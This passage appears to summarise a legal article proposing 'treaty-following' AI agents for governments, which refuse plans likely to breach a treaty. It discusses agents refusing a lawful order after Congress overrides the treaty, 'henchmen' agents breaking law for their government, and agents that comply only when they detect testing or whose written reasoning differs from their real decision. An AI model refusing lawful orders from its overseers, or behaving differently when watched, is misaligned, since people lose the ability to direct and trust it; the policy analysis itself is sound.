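1. The agent looks for treaty provisions that its goal or plan might violate.
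2. It works out what those provisions could mean, consulting the rulings of any tribunal the treaty has set up.
3. It estimates how likely its plan is to be a breach and compares that with the legal risk the parties have agreed to accept.
4. If the risk is too high, it refuses and may suggest another plan.

The article calls this a "self-executing" commitment, meaning that software carries it out, which is not what the term means in American law. It is meant to reduce the need for intrusive inspections and to prevent "henchmen", the article's word for AI agents that break a treaty for their government's benefit without an explicit order, so that officials can deny responsibility. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders or tell the press about them. An AI agent that is loyal to its government and indifferent to law would be less likely to do either.

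After an override, such agents would act differently depending on which text they follow. Suppose that after the 2033 act the Pentagon asked its agents to plan a training run of 10²⁷ operations. Agents that followed the implementing statute would comply as soon as Congress changed it, while agents that followed the treaty itself would refuse, even though the run was now legal in the United States. The article raises this choice without fully settling it, but suggests that agents could often use the treaty text directly.

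The proposal covers only agents that governments use, so it would not have stopped the companies that the 2033 act was meant to free. A treaty could require companies to use such agents too, but that requirement would need a statute, which Congress could repeal.

There are also technical problems. An AI agent may follow the treaty only when it detects that it is being tested, and its written reasoning may not be what produced its decision. Legal skill seems to be a smaller obstacle. When researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in a major international law competition for students in 2025, the judges gave them average to superior scores but found the legal analysis weaker than the organization.

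The most basic weakness of treaty-following agents is that a government can retrain or replace its own. Other countries would need to verify that the agents in use were the ones they had tested and still had the treaty in their instructions. Congress could order an agency to switch to agents without the restriction, and many Americans would object to government software that refused a lawful order from elected officials. If Congress and the President were determined to undo the commitment, treaty-following agents would probably delay them only until the government replaced the agents.
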